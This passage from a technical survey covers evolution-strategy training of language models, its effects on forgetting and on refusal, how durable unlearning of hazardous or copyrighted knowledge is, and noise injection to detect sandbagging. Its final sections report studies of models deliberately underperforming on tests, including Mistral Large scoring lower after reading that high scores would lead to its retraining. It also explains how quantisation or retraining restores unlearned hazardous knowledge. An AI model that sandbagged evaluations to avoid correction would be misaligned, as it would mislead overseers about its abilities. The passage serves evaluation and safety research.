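The runs in the table with clear forgetting drifted by 0.002 or more per weight, while those with little or no forgetting drifted by about 0.001 or less. This suggests that the papers contradict each other less than their titles imply. The models and benchmarks differ, so the table can't establish a safe limit on drift.

The models also learned less from ES's smaller steps. ES raised GSM8K accuracy by 2.9 and 3.9 points on the two smaller models and lowered it by 0.8 on the largest, while GRPO raised it by 7.8, 7.0 and 0.5. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the models would have forgotten under ES if they had learned as much as they did under GRPO.

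The August study also argues that only a small subset of the weight changes improves performance. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, resetting the smallest 79% of the changes removed only 11% of the gain on GSM8K, but those changes made up only 30% of the squared length of the total change. Resetting 92% removed 59% of the squared length and 41% of the gain, and resetting 98% removed 80% of the squared length and 87% of the gain. The gain falls roughly in proportion to the squared length, as it would if a weak useful signal were spread over all the weights. The result therefore supports the claim that most individual changes matter little, but it does not identify a special set of weights that ES could have searched alone.

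ES preserved performance on untrained tasks better than GRPO on one measure, the share of questions for which at least one of 32 sampled answers was correct. This share rose under ES by 0.8, 2.2 and 0.2 points for the three models and fell under GRPO by 0.1, 1.6 and 1.6. GRPO tends to concentrate a model on fewer kinds of answer, a loss that single-answer accuracy does not detect. Keeping more kinds of answer could help or harm safety, because a method that preserves uncommon correct answers may also preserve uncommon harmful ones.

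### Limiting the drift

According to the formula α²Td/N, an engineer can reduce drift by training for fewer updates or using a larger population. Training for fewer updates requires no extra computation, and in Abdi and colleagues' experiment, stopping at update 200 would have avoided 60% of the squared drift with almost no loss on Countdown. Increasing the population from 30 to 256 perturbations requires more than eight times as many answers per update.

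Schweighofer and colleagues propose anchored weight decay, which pulls the weights back towards their original values θ_0 after each update:

θ ← θ − αλ(θ − θ_0)

With their settings, α = 0.0005 and λ = 10, each update pulls the weights 0.5% of the way back to their starting values. Under this pull, a random walk stops growing at the size it would reach after about 100 updates without it. For a population of 30, that size is about 0.0009 per weight, close to the figure for 128 perturbations without the pull. The measured distances also converged to about the same level. The useful part of the change survives because reward-driven updates keep restoring it.

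In three runs, the average loss on other tasks fell from 5.2 points to 1.0, while the gain on Countdown fell only from 45.3 to 43.8. A variant that subtracts a fixed amount from each weight's change and sets the smallest changes to zero did about as well. Anchoring added 1% to 2% to the running time. If λ is too large, the model stops learning the task, so Schweighofer and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until task accuracy matches that of ordinary ES.

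The pull is equally strong on all weights because nobody can list every ability a general model should keep. If engineers have such a list, they could pull harder on the weights those abilities depend on, as elastic weight consolidation does in gradient-based training. They could also reduce d by searching only some of the weights. The August study leaves such restricted updates for future work.

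None of these measures tests whether the model has kept an ability. ISAR's rule for the underwater vehicle did test behaviour directly, since it rejected any change that made a protected case fail. Anchoring limits only how far the weights move, and how far they can move safely depends on how sensitive each ability is to weight changes, which nobody has measured.

### Whether refusal survives

Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) shows that attacks on Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion weights succeeded more often after gradient-based training on school mathematics, sentiment classification or code. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026), models from three families refused 96% to 99% of harmful requests at first and about 70% to 75% after 500 steps of self-training. Both training algorithms in that study use gradient-based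 reinforcement learning, despite the word "evolution" in its title, so its figures are not direct evidence about ES.

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published measurements of refusal or any other safeguard before and after ES training on an unrelated task. Schweighofer and colleagues state that whether anchored weight decay can preserve alignment or safety properties "has not been tested yet", and Cognizant names the question as the next phase of its research.

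Accuracy on general benchmarks is a poor substitute for testing safeguards directly. MMLU and IFEval scores moved in opposite directions in the same ES run, so whether a model keeps one ability does not predict whether it keeps another. Small losses also matter more for safeguards. A two-point drop on HellaSwag would hardly matter, but a model whose refusal rate drops from 99% to 97% complies with three times as many harmful requests.

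The random-walk account suggests a quick first check. Hoy and colleagues found that moving a model along its ES update damaged MMLU and IFEval about as much as moving it the same distance in a random direction. An engineer could therefore add random noise of the expected size, such as 0.002 per weight, to the original model and count its refusals before training anything. This would miss any effect of the reward itself. For example, a reward for always producing an answer might make a model comply more readily. Because losses varied so much between runs in the existing experiments, a full test would need several ES runs, with and without anchoring, and would measure refusals of both harmful and harmless requests throughout each run.

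A safety correction made with ES would cause the same drift. The size of the drift depends on the learning rate, the population size and the number of updates, and hardly at all on what the reward measures. Training refusal would therefore shift the weights behind arithmetic or general knowledge as far as training on Countdown does, so engineers would need to test those abilities too, or include them in the reward.

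## Making removed knowledge harder to restore

ES can weaken abilities that a language model should keep. Unlearning deliberately trains a model to lose chosen knowledge, often about hazardous biology, while keeping the rest. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that much of this knowledge also has beneficial uses, and that a model may use the harmless knowledge it retains to reconstruct what it lost.

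Unlearning would ideally produce the model that developers would have got by training without the unwanted material. Retraining from scratch is usually too expensive, so they adjust the finished weights instead. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, distinguish real removal from suppression, where the model stops giving an answer but the knowledge can still be recovered. Many unlearned models seem only to suppress the knowledge, because compressing them or training them a little further brings it back.

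*Downgrade to Upgrade* (Lang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2025) reported that zeroth-order optimisation makes unlearning more durable. The loss function was differentiable, so the researchers could have used gradients, but they expected a noisier method to find weights that tolerate disturbance better.

### The unlearning loss

Most methods minimise a sum of two losses:

ℓ(θ) = ℓ_f(θ) + λ · ℓ_r(θ)

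The forget loss ℓ_f is low when the model does badly on material it should forget. The retain loss ℓ_r is low when the model does well on material it should keep. λ sets the balance between the two losses.

Lang and colleagues used three forget losses. GradDiff reverses the sign of the ordinary training loss, which pushes down the probability of the unwanted text without limit. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) pushes less as the text becomes less probable. If r is the text's current probability divided by its original probability, NPO's push on the log-probability is 2r^β/(1 + r^β) times GradDiff's. The two are equal at the start, when r is 1. With β = 0.1, which Lang and colleagues used, NPO's push falls to 18% of GradDiff's once a passage has become ten billion times less probable, which can happen quickly for a long passage. The third method, RMU, moves the network's internal signals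 on unwanted text towards a random vector.

### Why the knowledge comes back

Developers often compress a model by quantisation, which rounds its weights to a few evenly spaced values. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested unlearning methods that include a retain loss. The unlearned models kept 21% of the targeted knowledge on average, but 83% after rounding to 4 bits.

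They attribute this to how little unlearning changes the weights. With N bits, the spacing between allowed values is the largest weight in a block divided by 2^(N−1). If the largest weight is 0.2, 4-bit rounding has a spacing of 0.025. A weight of 0.031 then rounds to 0.025, and still does if unlearning raises it to 0.033. A change of 0.002 alters the rounded value of only about 8% of weights, so the compressed unlearned model closely resembles the compressed original.

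Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, offer a different explanation. They find that unlearned models sit in a narrow region of weight space where the forgetting holds, and that rounding the weights pushes them out of it. This implies that a durable method must find a flatter region, whereas the first explanation implies that it must move the weights farther.

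In the harsher test, researchers retrain the unlearned model on some of the removed material and measure how much of the rest returns, or how well the model does on the whole subject. A model that had truly lost the knowledge should have to relearn it from scratch.

### Optimiser grades

Lang and colleagues kept the unlearning loss fixed and changed the optimiser, the rule that turns the loss into weight changes. They rank optimisers by grade, meaning how much information about the loss each one uses:

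| Grade | Optimisers tested | Information used |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order | Sophia | gradient and estimated curvature |
| First-order | Adam | gradient |
| Compressed first-order | 8-bit Adam, signAdam, signSGD | gradient rounded to 8 bits, or only its sign |
| Zeroth-order | AdaZO | loss values at perturbed weights |

Adam is the usual choice for unlearning. AdaZO uses the two-point estimate from the first section, with refinements that reduce its variance.

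In a first test with NPO, the first- and second-order optimisers unlearned about equally well. After 4-bit quantisation, Sophia's model recovered the most knowledge, followed by Adam's, while signAdam's recovered less. Lang and colleagues suggest that compression acts as a "denoiser" that maps disturbed weights onto the same values. But signAdam rounds the update, not the weights. A simpler possible explanation is that a sign-based step moves every weight by the full learning rate, however small its gradient, so more weights end up far enough from their old values to survive rounding.

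### Zeroth-order unlearning

The main tests use MUSE, a benchmark for removing copyrighted text. The goal is to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter novels from one model with 7 billion weights, and of a set of BBC News articles from another. MUSE scores verbatim recall by how closely the model's continuation of a passage matches the real text, and factual recall by its answers to questions about the material. It also scores answers to questions about related material that the model should retain. All scores run from 0 to 100.

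The table shows results for NPO on the Harry Potter books. The first column gives verbatim recall before and after 4-bit quantisation, and the other two give scores before and after 100 steps of retraining.

| | Verbatim recall | Factual recall | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.8 → 85.3 | 59.4 → 36.8 | 66.9 → 50.5 |
| Adam | 0 → 48.5 | 0 → 34.8 | 53.7 → 51.0 |
| signAdam | 0 → 30.7 | 0 → 25.8 | 35.9 → 52.5 |
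| signSGD | 0 → 15.6 | 0 → 20.6 | 44.5 → 42.0 |
| Zeroth-order | 20.7 → 16.2 | 23.9 → 16.4 | 36.6 → 21.1 |

Unlearning with Adam appears to erase the books completely, but retraining raises factual recall to 34.8, close to the 36.8 that the original model scores after the same retraining. Zeroth-order unlearning initially leaves more recall and loses more of the related knowledge. However, its model has the lowest recall in the table after retraining and the second lowest after quantisation, slightly above signSGD's.

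The initial weakness may be smaller than it looks. A fluent model that had never seen the novels would still produce some common words that appear in the true continuation, so a verbatim score of exactly 0 suggests broken or empty output more than clean removal. It is unclear how much of the zeroth-order model's score of 20.7 reflects real memory of the novels.

Lang and colleagues tested Zephyr-7B-beta on the biology section of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Zeroth-order unlearning was again weaker at first, but after longer retraining it was the most durable method, ahead even of the hybrid described below. Whether it lowered scores on general benchmarks more than Adam did depended on the forget loss. The original model averaged 53.3 across HellaSwag, TruthfulQA (truthful answers) and ARC-Challenge (school science). With RMU, the average fell to 41.5 under zeroth-order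 optimisation and stayed at 53.4 under Adam. With NPO, it fell to 41.1 under zeroth-order optimisation and 33.1 under Adam.

The TOFU benchmark tests whether a model can forget information about invented authors. On a model with 7 billion weights, zeroth-order NPO again removed less knowledge than Adam at first, but retraining restored less.

### Alternating with Adam

To combine Adam's thorough forgetting with the durability of zeroth-order steps, Lang and colleagues alternate the two.

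```
θ ← original model
repeat:
    20 steps of Adam on ℓ_f + λ·ℓ_r
    20 steps of zeroth-order descent on the same loss
```

The run ends with zeroth-order steps. Making each block 5 or 100 steps long hardly changed durability on the Harry Potter books. Halving the zeroth-order share of each round reduced durability, and halving Adam's share slightly weakened the forgetting.

On the Harry Potter books, the hybrid with either NPO or GradDiff had verbatim and factual recall of 0 before and after both tests. With NPO, it also scored 54.8 on retained knowledge, slightly above Adam. Results on BBC News were mixed. With NPO, factual recall fell from 35.9 to 32.0 after retraining, but with GradDiff it rose from 25.7 to 40.0, and verbatim recall rose from 9.2 to 19.0 after quantisation. On WMDP and TOFU, the hybrid removed knowledge about as well as Adam or better, and less of it returned after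 retraining than with Adam.

The perfect scores on Harry Potter came with a large loss of general ability. After hybrid unlearning with NPO, the model scored 28.4 on HellaSwag and 23.5 on ARC-Challenge, down from 50.0 and 37.3. Random guessing scores about 25 on each. Adam with NPO did nearly as much damage, scoring 31.0 and 27.3. With GradDiff, Adam kept scores of 41.7 and 33.6, while the hybrid fell to 30.8 and 24.2. Lang and colleagues conclude that lower-grade optimisers do not necessarily compromise general abilities, which is true in some settings but not in the one where the hybrid looks best.

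### A separate region of weight space

Lang and colleagues attribute the durability of zeroth-order unlearning to its smoothed objective, which should favour weights surrounded by others that also lack the removed knowledge. Small disturbances, such as rounding, would then undo less of the unlearning.

They also propose that these steps lead to a different region of weight space from Adam's. To test this, they took two unlearned models with weights θ₁ and θ₂ and scored the mixtures

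θ(a) = a·θ₁ + (1 − a)·θ₂

for values of a between 0 and 1. If the scores stay level along this line, the two models count as part of one connected region. They stayed level between Adam and the sign-based optimisers, but not between Adam and the zeroth-order method.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Adam and zeroth-order models have very different scores. On the Harry Potter books, factual recall is 0 at one end of the line and 23.9 at the other, so it has to change somewhere in between. If the models were in two separate regions, there would be a barrier, a stretch of the line where the mixtures do worse than both ends. Even a barrier would show only that the regions differ, not that one is more durable.

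### Smoothing with ordinary gradients

Gradient descent can minimise a smoothed loss too. It adds random noise to the weights, backpropagates through the perturbed network and averages the results. In an earlier paper from the same group, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, tried this along with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which protects against the worst perturbation instead of the average one:

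minimise over θ: max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of ℓ_f(θ + δ), plus λ · ℓ_r(θ)

SAM approximates the worst δ by taking a step of length ρ along the gradient. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where low accuracy means successful unlearning and guessing scores 25%.

| | Before retraining | After a short test | After a longer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 43% | 63% |
| NPO with random smoothing | 26% | 35% | 58% |
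| NPO with SAM | 26% | 30% | 41% |

Both kinds of smoothing helped, so a method can use gradients throughout and still become more tolerant of noise. Random smoothing lowered accuracy by 8 points in the short test and 5 in the longer one, while SAM lowered it by 13 and 22.

Lang and colleagues included gradient-based random smoothing as a baseline, which allows a direct check of their explanation. The table shows recall of the removed material after each test.

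| | Adam | Random smoothing with gradients | Zeroth-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Verbatim recall after quantisation** | | | |
| Books, NPO | 48.5 | 34.5 | 16.2 |
| Books, GradDiff | 60.5 | 0.6 | 11.5 |
| News, NPO | 34.0 | 29.5 | 17.3 |
| News, GradDiff | 26.2 | 25.9 | 16.7 |
| **Factual recall after retraining** | | | |
| Books, NPO | 34.8 | 23.4 | 16.4 |
| Books, GradDiff | 31.6 | 27.4 | 4.0 |
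| News, NPO | 50.0 | 46.9 | 26.3 |
| News, GradDiff | 48.2 | 52.8 | 15.8 |

Smoothing with gradients beat Adam in seven of the eight comparisons. It achieved a median of about a fifth of the zeroth-order method's gain over Adam, with a range from below zero to above 100%. If smoothing explained the whole gain, the two methods should make removal about equally durable, since both descend a loss averaged over random perturbations.

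The zeroth-order method may do very little smoothing. As the paper describes it, each perturbation is a vector of length μ spread over all 7 billion weights, so a typical weight moves by about μ/84,000. Unless μ is very large or the code rescales the vector, the smoothed loss is almost identical to the original. The noise that matters more likely comes from the updates, which follow a poor estimate of the gradient and scatter changes across the whole network.

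### Step size and the ability to learn

The optimisers also differed in how far they could move the weights. On MUSE, Lang and colleagues searched learning rates up to 0.00001 for the first-order methods, but up to 0.00005 for the zeroth-order and hybrid methods. On WMDP, Adam ran for 150 steps and the hybrid ran for 400, of which 200 were Adam steps. Zhang and colleagues had already proposed higher learning rates to keep quantisation from restoring removed knowledge, because larger weight changes survive rounding. Some of the advantage could therefore come from training longer and with bigger steps. Running Adam alone with the hybrid's learning rates and number of steps would show how much.

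A model can also resist relearning simply because it has become bad at learning anything, as Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Change Is Damage*. The MUSE results give some reason to suspect that zeroth-order unlearning has this effect. In all four combinations of dataset and forget loss, retraining on the removed material left the zeroth-order model worse at that material than before and cut its retained-knowledge score by between 30% and 59%. The original models also declined under the same retraining, but lost only 25% of that score on Books and 13% on News.

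The hybrid shows a milder version of this. After retraining on the Harry Potter books, most of the gradient-unlearned models scored between 42 and 53 on retained knowledge, regardless of their scores before retraining, while the hybrid with NPO fell from 54.8 to 38.5. Researchers could distinguish durable forgetting from a general loss of learning ability by training each unlearned model on an unrelated task and comparing how much each one learns.

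Li and colleagues build this check into their gradient-based method. During training, they apply the same simulated update to the protected model and to an unprotected copy, and penalise only the differences between the two on retained data. The method therefore does not penalise changes that learning would cause in any model. On average, this reduced the knowledge that returned after harmless fine-tuning by 9.9 points and raised accuracy on new tasks by 3.5 points.

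### Other gradient-based remedies

Several papers from 2026 make unlearning survive quantisation while still using backpropagation. Wang and colleagues round the most sensitive weights during unlearning, so that the model trains with the kind of rounding error that quantisation will later introduce. With one version of NPO on BBC News, this cut factual recall after 4-bit quantisation from 51.4 to 34.3, although retained knowledge also fell, from 48.2 to 37.2. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) confines the changes to small added matrices. On the Harry Potter books, quantisation then lowered the retained-knowledge score only from 59.7 to 58.1, compared with a drop from 60.1 to 50.2 when NPO trained all the weights.

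Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, challenge the idea that flatness is the main issue. They find that ordinary unlearning mostly changes a network's internal signals along the few directions in which those signals vary most, and that retraining reverses exactly those changes first. Their theory gives the share recovered along a direction as

1 − exp(−c · v · T)

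where v is the signal's variance along that direction, T the length of retraining and c a constant. If c·v·T is 3 for a dominant direction, retraining recovers 95% of the change. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it recovers 3%.

They therefore aim the unlearning loss at the low-variance directions. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, MLP Breaking, an existing method, reduced accuracy from 57.6% to 27.3%, but retraining raised it back to 55.8%. When Xiao and colleagues combined MLP Breaking with their own method and an earlier one that filters gradients in a similar way, accuracy after retraining was only 31.6%. The score on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, fell only slightly, from 65.1% to 64.7%. This is a better combination of durability and preserved ability than Lang and colleagues report for zeroth-order steps, though the models and tests differ.

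*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that the outcome of a retraining test depends heavily on its setup, and that some settings recover nothing from any model and so cannot measure durability. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), for example, tests NPO on the same model and biology questions as Fan and colleagues, with the same number of passes through the retraining data, but accuracy rises to 51%, compared with 63% in their test. With the paper's own method, accuracy stays at 26%.

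As of December 2026, no other group appears to have repeated Lang and colleagues' comparison of optimisers. Their later paper, *Position* (Liu, Lang and colleagues, 2026), says only that alternating zeroth-order and gradient steps "may yield solutions with improved robustness".

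## Random weight noise as a test for hidden abilities

The methods described so far use random perturbations to decide how to change a model's weights. Safety testers have also used noise to detect sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. A model that sandbagged on a test of dangerous abilities would look safer than it is. To check for this, testers add noise to copies of a finished model, measure how the scores change, and then discard the copies.

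### Scores that rise with noise

In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) assume that adding noise to a model's weights should almost never substantially improve its score if it is already performing as well as it can. In a sandbagging model, however, noise may disrupt the underperformance before it destroys the ability, which would raise the score.

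They add Gaussian noise to the weights, usually raising σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001. Beyond 0.01, the models became incoherent. They repeat the sweep with five random seeds, so a full test involves about 500 noisy copies. The result is

improvement ratio = highest score at any noise level / score without noise

A model that scores 40% without noise and 72% at the best noise level has a ratio of 1.8.

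Tice and colleagues made most of their models underperform by prompting them to answer badly. Two others were password-locked, meaning they had been trained to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. The largest model, Mistral Large, had an incentive to do badly but no instruction to do so. The table shows some of the 24 comparisons.

| Model | Cause of underperformance | Task | Ratio when honest | Ratio when sandbagging |
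|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | prompt | WMDP | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3-8B | prompt | ARC (school science) | 1.03 | 1.97 |
| Mistral-7B | prompt | GSM8K | 1.00 | 1.86 |
| Phi-3-medium | prompt | ARC | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | prompt | MMLU | 1.03 | 1.56 |
| Mistral-7B | password lock | WMDP | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B | password lock | GSM8K | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large | incentive | GSM8K | 1.08 | 1.52 |

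Average ratios were at most 1.14 for honest models and at least 1.18 for sandbagging models. A simple classifier given only the ratios told the two groups apart 96% of the time on models it had not trained on.

Some of the highest ratios may partly reflect random guessing rather than hidden ability. Phi-3-medium's ratio of 10.29 is possible only if it scored below 10% without noise. Random guessing among four options scores 25%, so noise that only scrambled its answers would have multiplied its score by at least 2.5. Scrambling can't explain the results on GSM8K, where the model has to write out a number. It also can't explain a control experiment in which Tice and colleagues told Llama-3-8B to keep its accuracy below various limits. Noise raised accuracy by more than 10% at every limit below 70%, including limits well above what guessing would score.

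The Mistral Large experiment is the most realistic. The prompt asked the model to do its best, but a file it read during the task said that developers would remove its knowledge of arithmetic if it scored above 5%. The model solved 66.6% of 30 problems. Two noisy copies solved all 30, and their written reasoning did not mention the file. If a copy's true accuracy were still two thirds, it would solve all 30 about once in 190,000 attempts, so picking the best of 500 copies can't account for the result. The underperformance was fragile, though, and disappeared without any noise when Tice and colleagues removed one phrase about monitoring from the prompt.

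### What the noise disrupts

Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only if noise disrupts the underperformance more than it disrupts the ability being tested. They expect a weaker effect on harder tasks, such as software engineering, because the abilities involved may be more fragile.

In small models, the behaviour that noise disrupts may be crude. Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, told three models to underperform on questions with ten options. Only Llama-3-8B clearly complied, and it did so mainly by favouring certain letters. It picked E for 51% of questions, and for 50% after Cacioli rotated the options. When the correct answer was at E, the model was right 72% of the time, far above its honest accuracy of 38%, so it was not working out the right answer and then avoiding it. Noise may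 disrupt a preference for one letter more easily than a considered decision to fail, so the noise test's success on prompted small models is limited evidence that it would work on more capable ones.

### Later audits

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test, led by the UK AI Security Institute. A red team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on some tasks, and a blue team tried to identify which models were sandbagging. The two teams tested weight noise together after the contest, when they already knew the answer.

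The average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where it was not. The difference was statistically significant, but the results varied too much to be useful. If the reported spreads (0.116 and 0.076) are standard deviations and the ratios follow bell curves, a threshold halfway between the averages would catch about 60% of the sandbagged tasks and wrongly flag 36% of the others. Taylor and colleagues judged the method unreliable, and computationally demanding for long tasks because it needs so many runs. Models that they had only prompted to sandbag typically had a ratio of about 2, which agrees with the earlier results.

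The difference between prompting and training can't be the whole explanation, since the password-locked models in the 2024 tests had ratios of 3 and 5. The size of the gap between a model's score and what it could score may also matter. A model that scores 60% but could score 70% can't have a ratio above 1.17, and the contest rules required a gap of only 10 points on one task.

Gradient-based training worked better. After training on a single correct demonstration of a task, every sandbagging model returned to full performance on that task. Some honest models improved too, so the method was more reliable at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. It also requires a correct demonstration, whereas weight noise needs only a way to score answers.

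A related method, adding noise to the internal signals of one layer, did no better on a different problem. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), it did not significantly help an auditor discover information that models had been trained to conceal.

### Honest models that improve

In March 2026, Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, reported results that undermine the premise behind the sandbagging test. They found that random noise improves many large models that nobody has made to underperform. They define the density of improvements as

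δ(m) = P[s(θ + σε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

where s is the score on a task. This is the probability that a random perturbation raises the score by at least m. They measured it for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, using σ = 0.001. On GSM8K, none of 500 noisy copies of the smallest model matched or beat the original, but 64% of the copies of the largest did. On Countdown, the share rose from 8% to 60%.

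If noise left a model's true accuracy unchanged and only altered which borderline questions it got right, about half of the copies would match or beat the original by luck. A share of 64% is therefore limited evidence of real improvement, and the figures mainly show that large models tolerate noise that harms small ones. The density of larger gains, such as 5 points, also rises with model size, which is better evidence that some copies really improve.

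Gan and Isola call the improved copies specialists, because a copy's ranking on one task does little to predict its ranking on others. They suggest that varied training data produces this variety. In a small experiment, they trained a network to continue simple curves and tested it on straight lines. Noise produced useful variants when the training data included many kinds of curve, but none without training. A network trained only on straight lines had almost no room to improve.

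They don't think the noise was simply undoing sandbagging, because their method improved the base version of OLMo-3-7B, whose training data and code are public and show no sign of deliberate underperformance.

### Guess, select and vote

Their method, RandOpt, tests thousands of perturbations and combines the answers of the best.

```
for i = 1 … 5,000:
    draw noise ε_i and choose σ_i from 0.001, 0.002, 0.003
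    R_i ← accuracy of θ + σ_i·ε_i on 200 training problems
keep the 50 noisy copies with the highest R_i
for each new question:
    all 50 copies answer; return the most common answer
```

Unlike ES, RandOpt never updates the starting weights, so all the copies can run at once. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved. All trained methods used the same amount of training computation.

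| | Original | GRPO | ES | RandOpt | ES with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 0.1 | 13.0 | 14.9 | 8.4 | 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Countdown | 10.0 | 32.6 | 55.6 | 58.4 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 79.8 | 83.2 | 85.8 | 87.1 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-500 | 58.6 | 64.6 | 61.9 | 68.7 | 67.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 10.8 | 10.0 | 60.3 | 63.6 | 62.5 |

RandOpt has an advantage over GRPO and ordinary ES here because it answers each question 50 times and takes a vote. When ES also uses voting, the two perform about equally well on the larger models. The GRPO run on Llama was probably badly tuned, since the same model reached about 50% on Countdown in Qiu and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs.

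Much of the gain comes from voting. On MATH-500, the original Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 43.2% of problems, the best single copy solved 48.5%, and 50 copies voting together solved 59.7%. Gan and Isola reduced the compute needed for voting by training one model on the group's answers. This training kept most of the gain on GSM8K, but it uses gradients.

Some of the remaining gain comes from formatting. In a breakdown for Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, 19.0% of all test questions became correct only because the answer was now in the required format, and 12.3% because the answer itself was now right. These figures imply that the original model scored about 56%, far below the 79.8% in the main results, so the breakdown probably used a stricter checker.

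### Choosing a single copy

Repairing a model usually requires one set of weights rather than 50. Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, therefore reran the search and kept only the best copy. With 1,000 candidates, this raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on new GSM8K problems from 61.5% to 66.1%. On MATH-500, it raised the score from 58.0% to 63.3% on the problems used for selection but lowered it from 41.0% to 39.8% on new ones.

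Luck alone can produce such a gap. Suppose noise changes whether an answer is right on 10% of 200 problems, equally often in each direction. A copy's score would typically differ from the original's by about 2.2 points, and the best of 1,000 copies would score about 7 points higher than the original without being any better. A more efficient search doesn't solve this. Cendra and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to earlier scores to choose the next candidate. It reached the highest selection scores on MATH-500, but the models it chose did worse than the originals on new problems.

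Their results are also relevant to sandbagging. For models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights, the best of only 200 noisy copies scored 1.8 to 2.1 times as high as the original on the Countdown problems used to select that copy. Nobody had told these models to underperform, yet their ratios are at least as high as the median of 1.8 among Tice and colleagues' sandbagging models. A high ratio is a sign that a model can do better, but not evidence of why it did badly. Testers would need to compare the ratio with those of honest models on the same task.

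### Noise on the outputs alone

In October 2026, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, showed that RandOpt's gains do not require changing the weights. Before choosing each token, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. They draw one random number per token and add it to these scores:

perturbed scores = original scores + σε

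Each variant keeps the same random numbers for every token it writes and every question it answers. One variant might slightly favour "so" over "because" throughout, which could change its reasoning. Selection and voting then work as in RandOpt.

On MATH-500, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct solved 63.3% of problems without noise, 74.7% with weight noise and 81.3% with output noise, using 1,000 candidates for each kind of noise. Output noise led weight noise by 20 of about 300 test problems, but this lead nearly disappears when weight noise gets 5,000 candidates, as the table shows. Plain voting means taking the most common of many answers sampled from the unchanged model.

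| | Original | Plain voting | Weight noise, 5,000 candidates | Output noise, 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 92.1 | 91.7 | 90.7 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.4 | 89.8 | 91.9 |
| MATH-500 | 63.3 | 77.7 | 80.7 | 81.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 38.0 | 49.8 | 48.3 | 52.5 |
| MBPP (programming) | 64.3 | 74.4 | 76.1 | 73.2 |
| USPTO (chemistry) | 28.6 | 36.3 | 42.6 | 42.7 |

With 5,000 candidates each and Gan and Isola's original settings, output noise and weight noise were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Each was better on three of the other six. These results suggest that output noise works about as well as weight noise.

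Plain voting also explains most of the gain on this model. In Gan and Isola's tests, plain voting raised the same model's MATH-500 score by only 0.9 points. Dufour and colleagues allowed longer answers, which may account for part of the difference. Selection mattered more for weaker models because their unfiltered answers were too unreliable for voting to help as much.

Small weight changes affect a model's answers by shifting its output scores, and for small σ the shift is roughly proportional to the noise. Dufour and colleagues tested this approximation at σ = 0.001 and found that it correctly predicted 89.7% of the cases in which weight noise changed the model's preferred token. So a noisy copy can solve more problems without containing a new way of reasoning. However, their language experiments only went up to models with 7 billion weights, and Gan and Isola found the highest densities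 in larger models.

### Behaviours that random noise does not find

Mathematical benchmarks may be unusually easy to improve by chance. *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) tested 18 models on nine other behaviours, including answering in a particular language or persona, returning the last word of the input, and applying a letter cipher.

They first used gradients to train a shift, which is a fixed vector for each layer, added to the model's internal signals on every input. They then stretched, shrank and rotated the shift to see how far it could change before the behaviour lost half its gain. On average across behaviours and models, that point came when the shift was shrunk to about 0.6 times its trained length, stretched to about 1.9 times, or rotated by 50 degrees. The range of shifts that still work gives the width of the behaviour's region.

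Separately, Gröger and colleagues tested 300 random weight perturbations per model, kept the 20 highest-scoring ones, and checked whether any still improved the behaviour on new inputs. On GSM8K, the search found an improvement in 12 of the 18 models. Across the nine behaviours, it found an improvement for 17% of the model-behaviour pairs whose regions were in the widest quarter and for none of the pairs in the narrowest quarter. For the three behaviours with the narrowest regions, it found no improvement in any model.

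A failed search of 300 random perturbations shows that improvements are rare, not that they don't exist. If 1 perturbation in 100 improved a behaviour, the search would find at least one improvement 95% of the time, but if only 1 in 10,000 did, it would find none 97% of the time.

### Finding safe or unsafe variants by chance

None of these studies measured whether noise changes how often a model refuses harmful requests. Their results suggest that a search could easily find a noisy copy that appears safer, but that confirming the improvement could be hard. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests, and noise changes which ones it fails to refuse without changing the rate. About 13% of noisy copies would then refuse all 200 requests in a test set, so a search over 5,000 copies would produce about 670 perfect scores by luck. An engineer would have to retest the best copies on many new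 requests.

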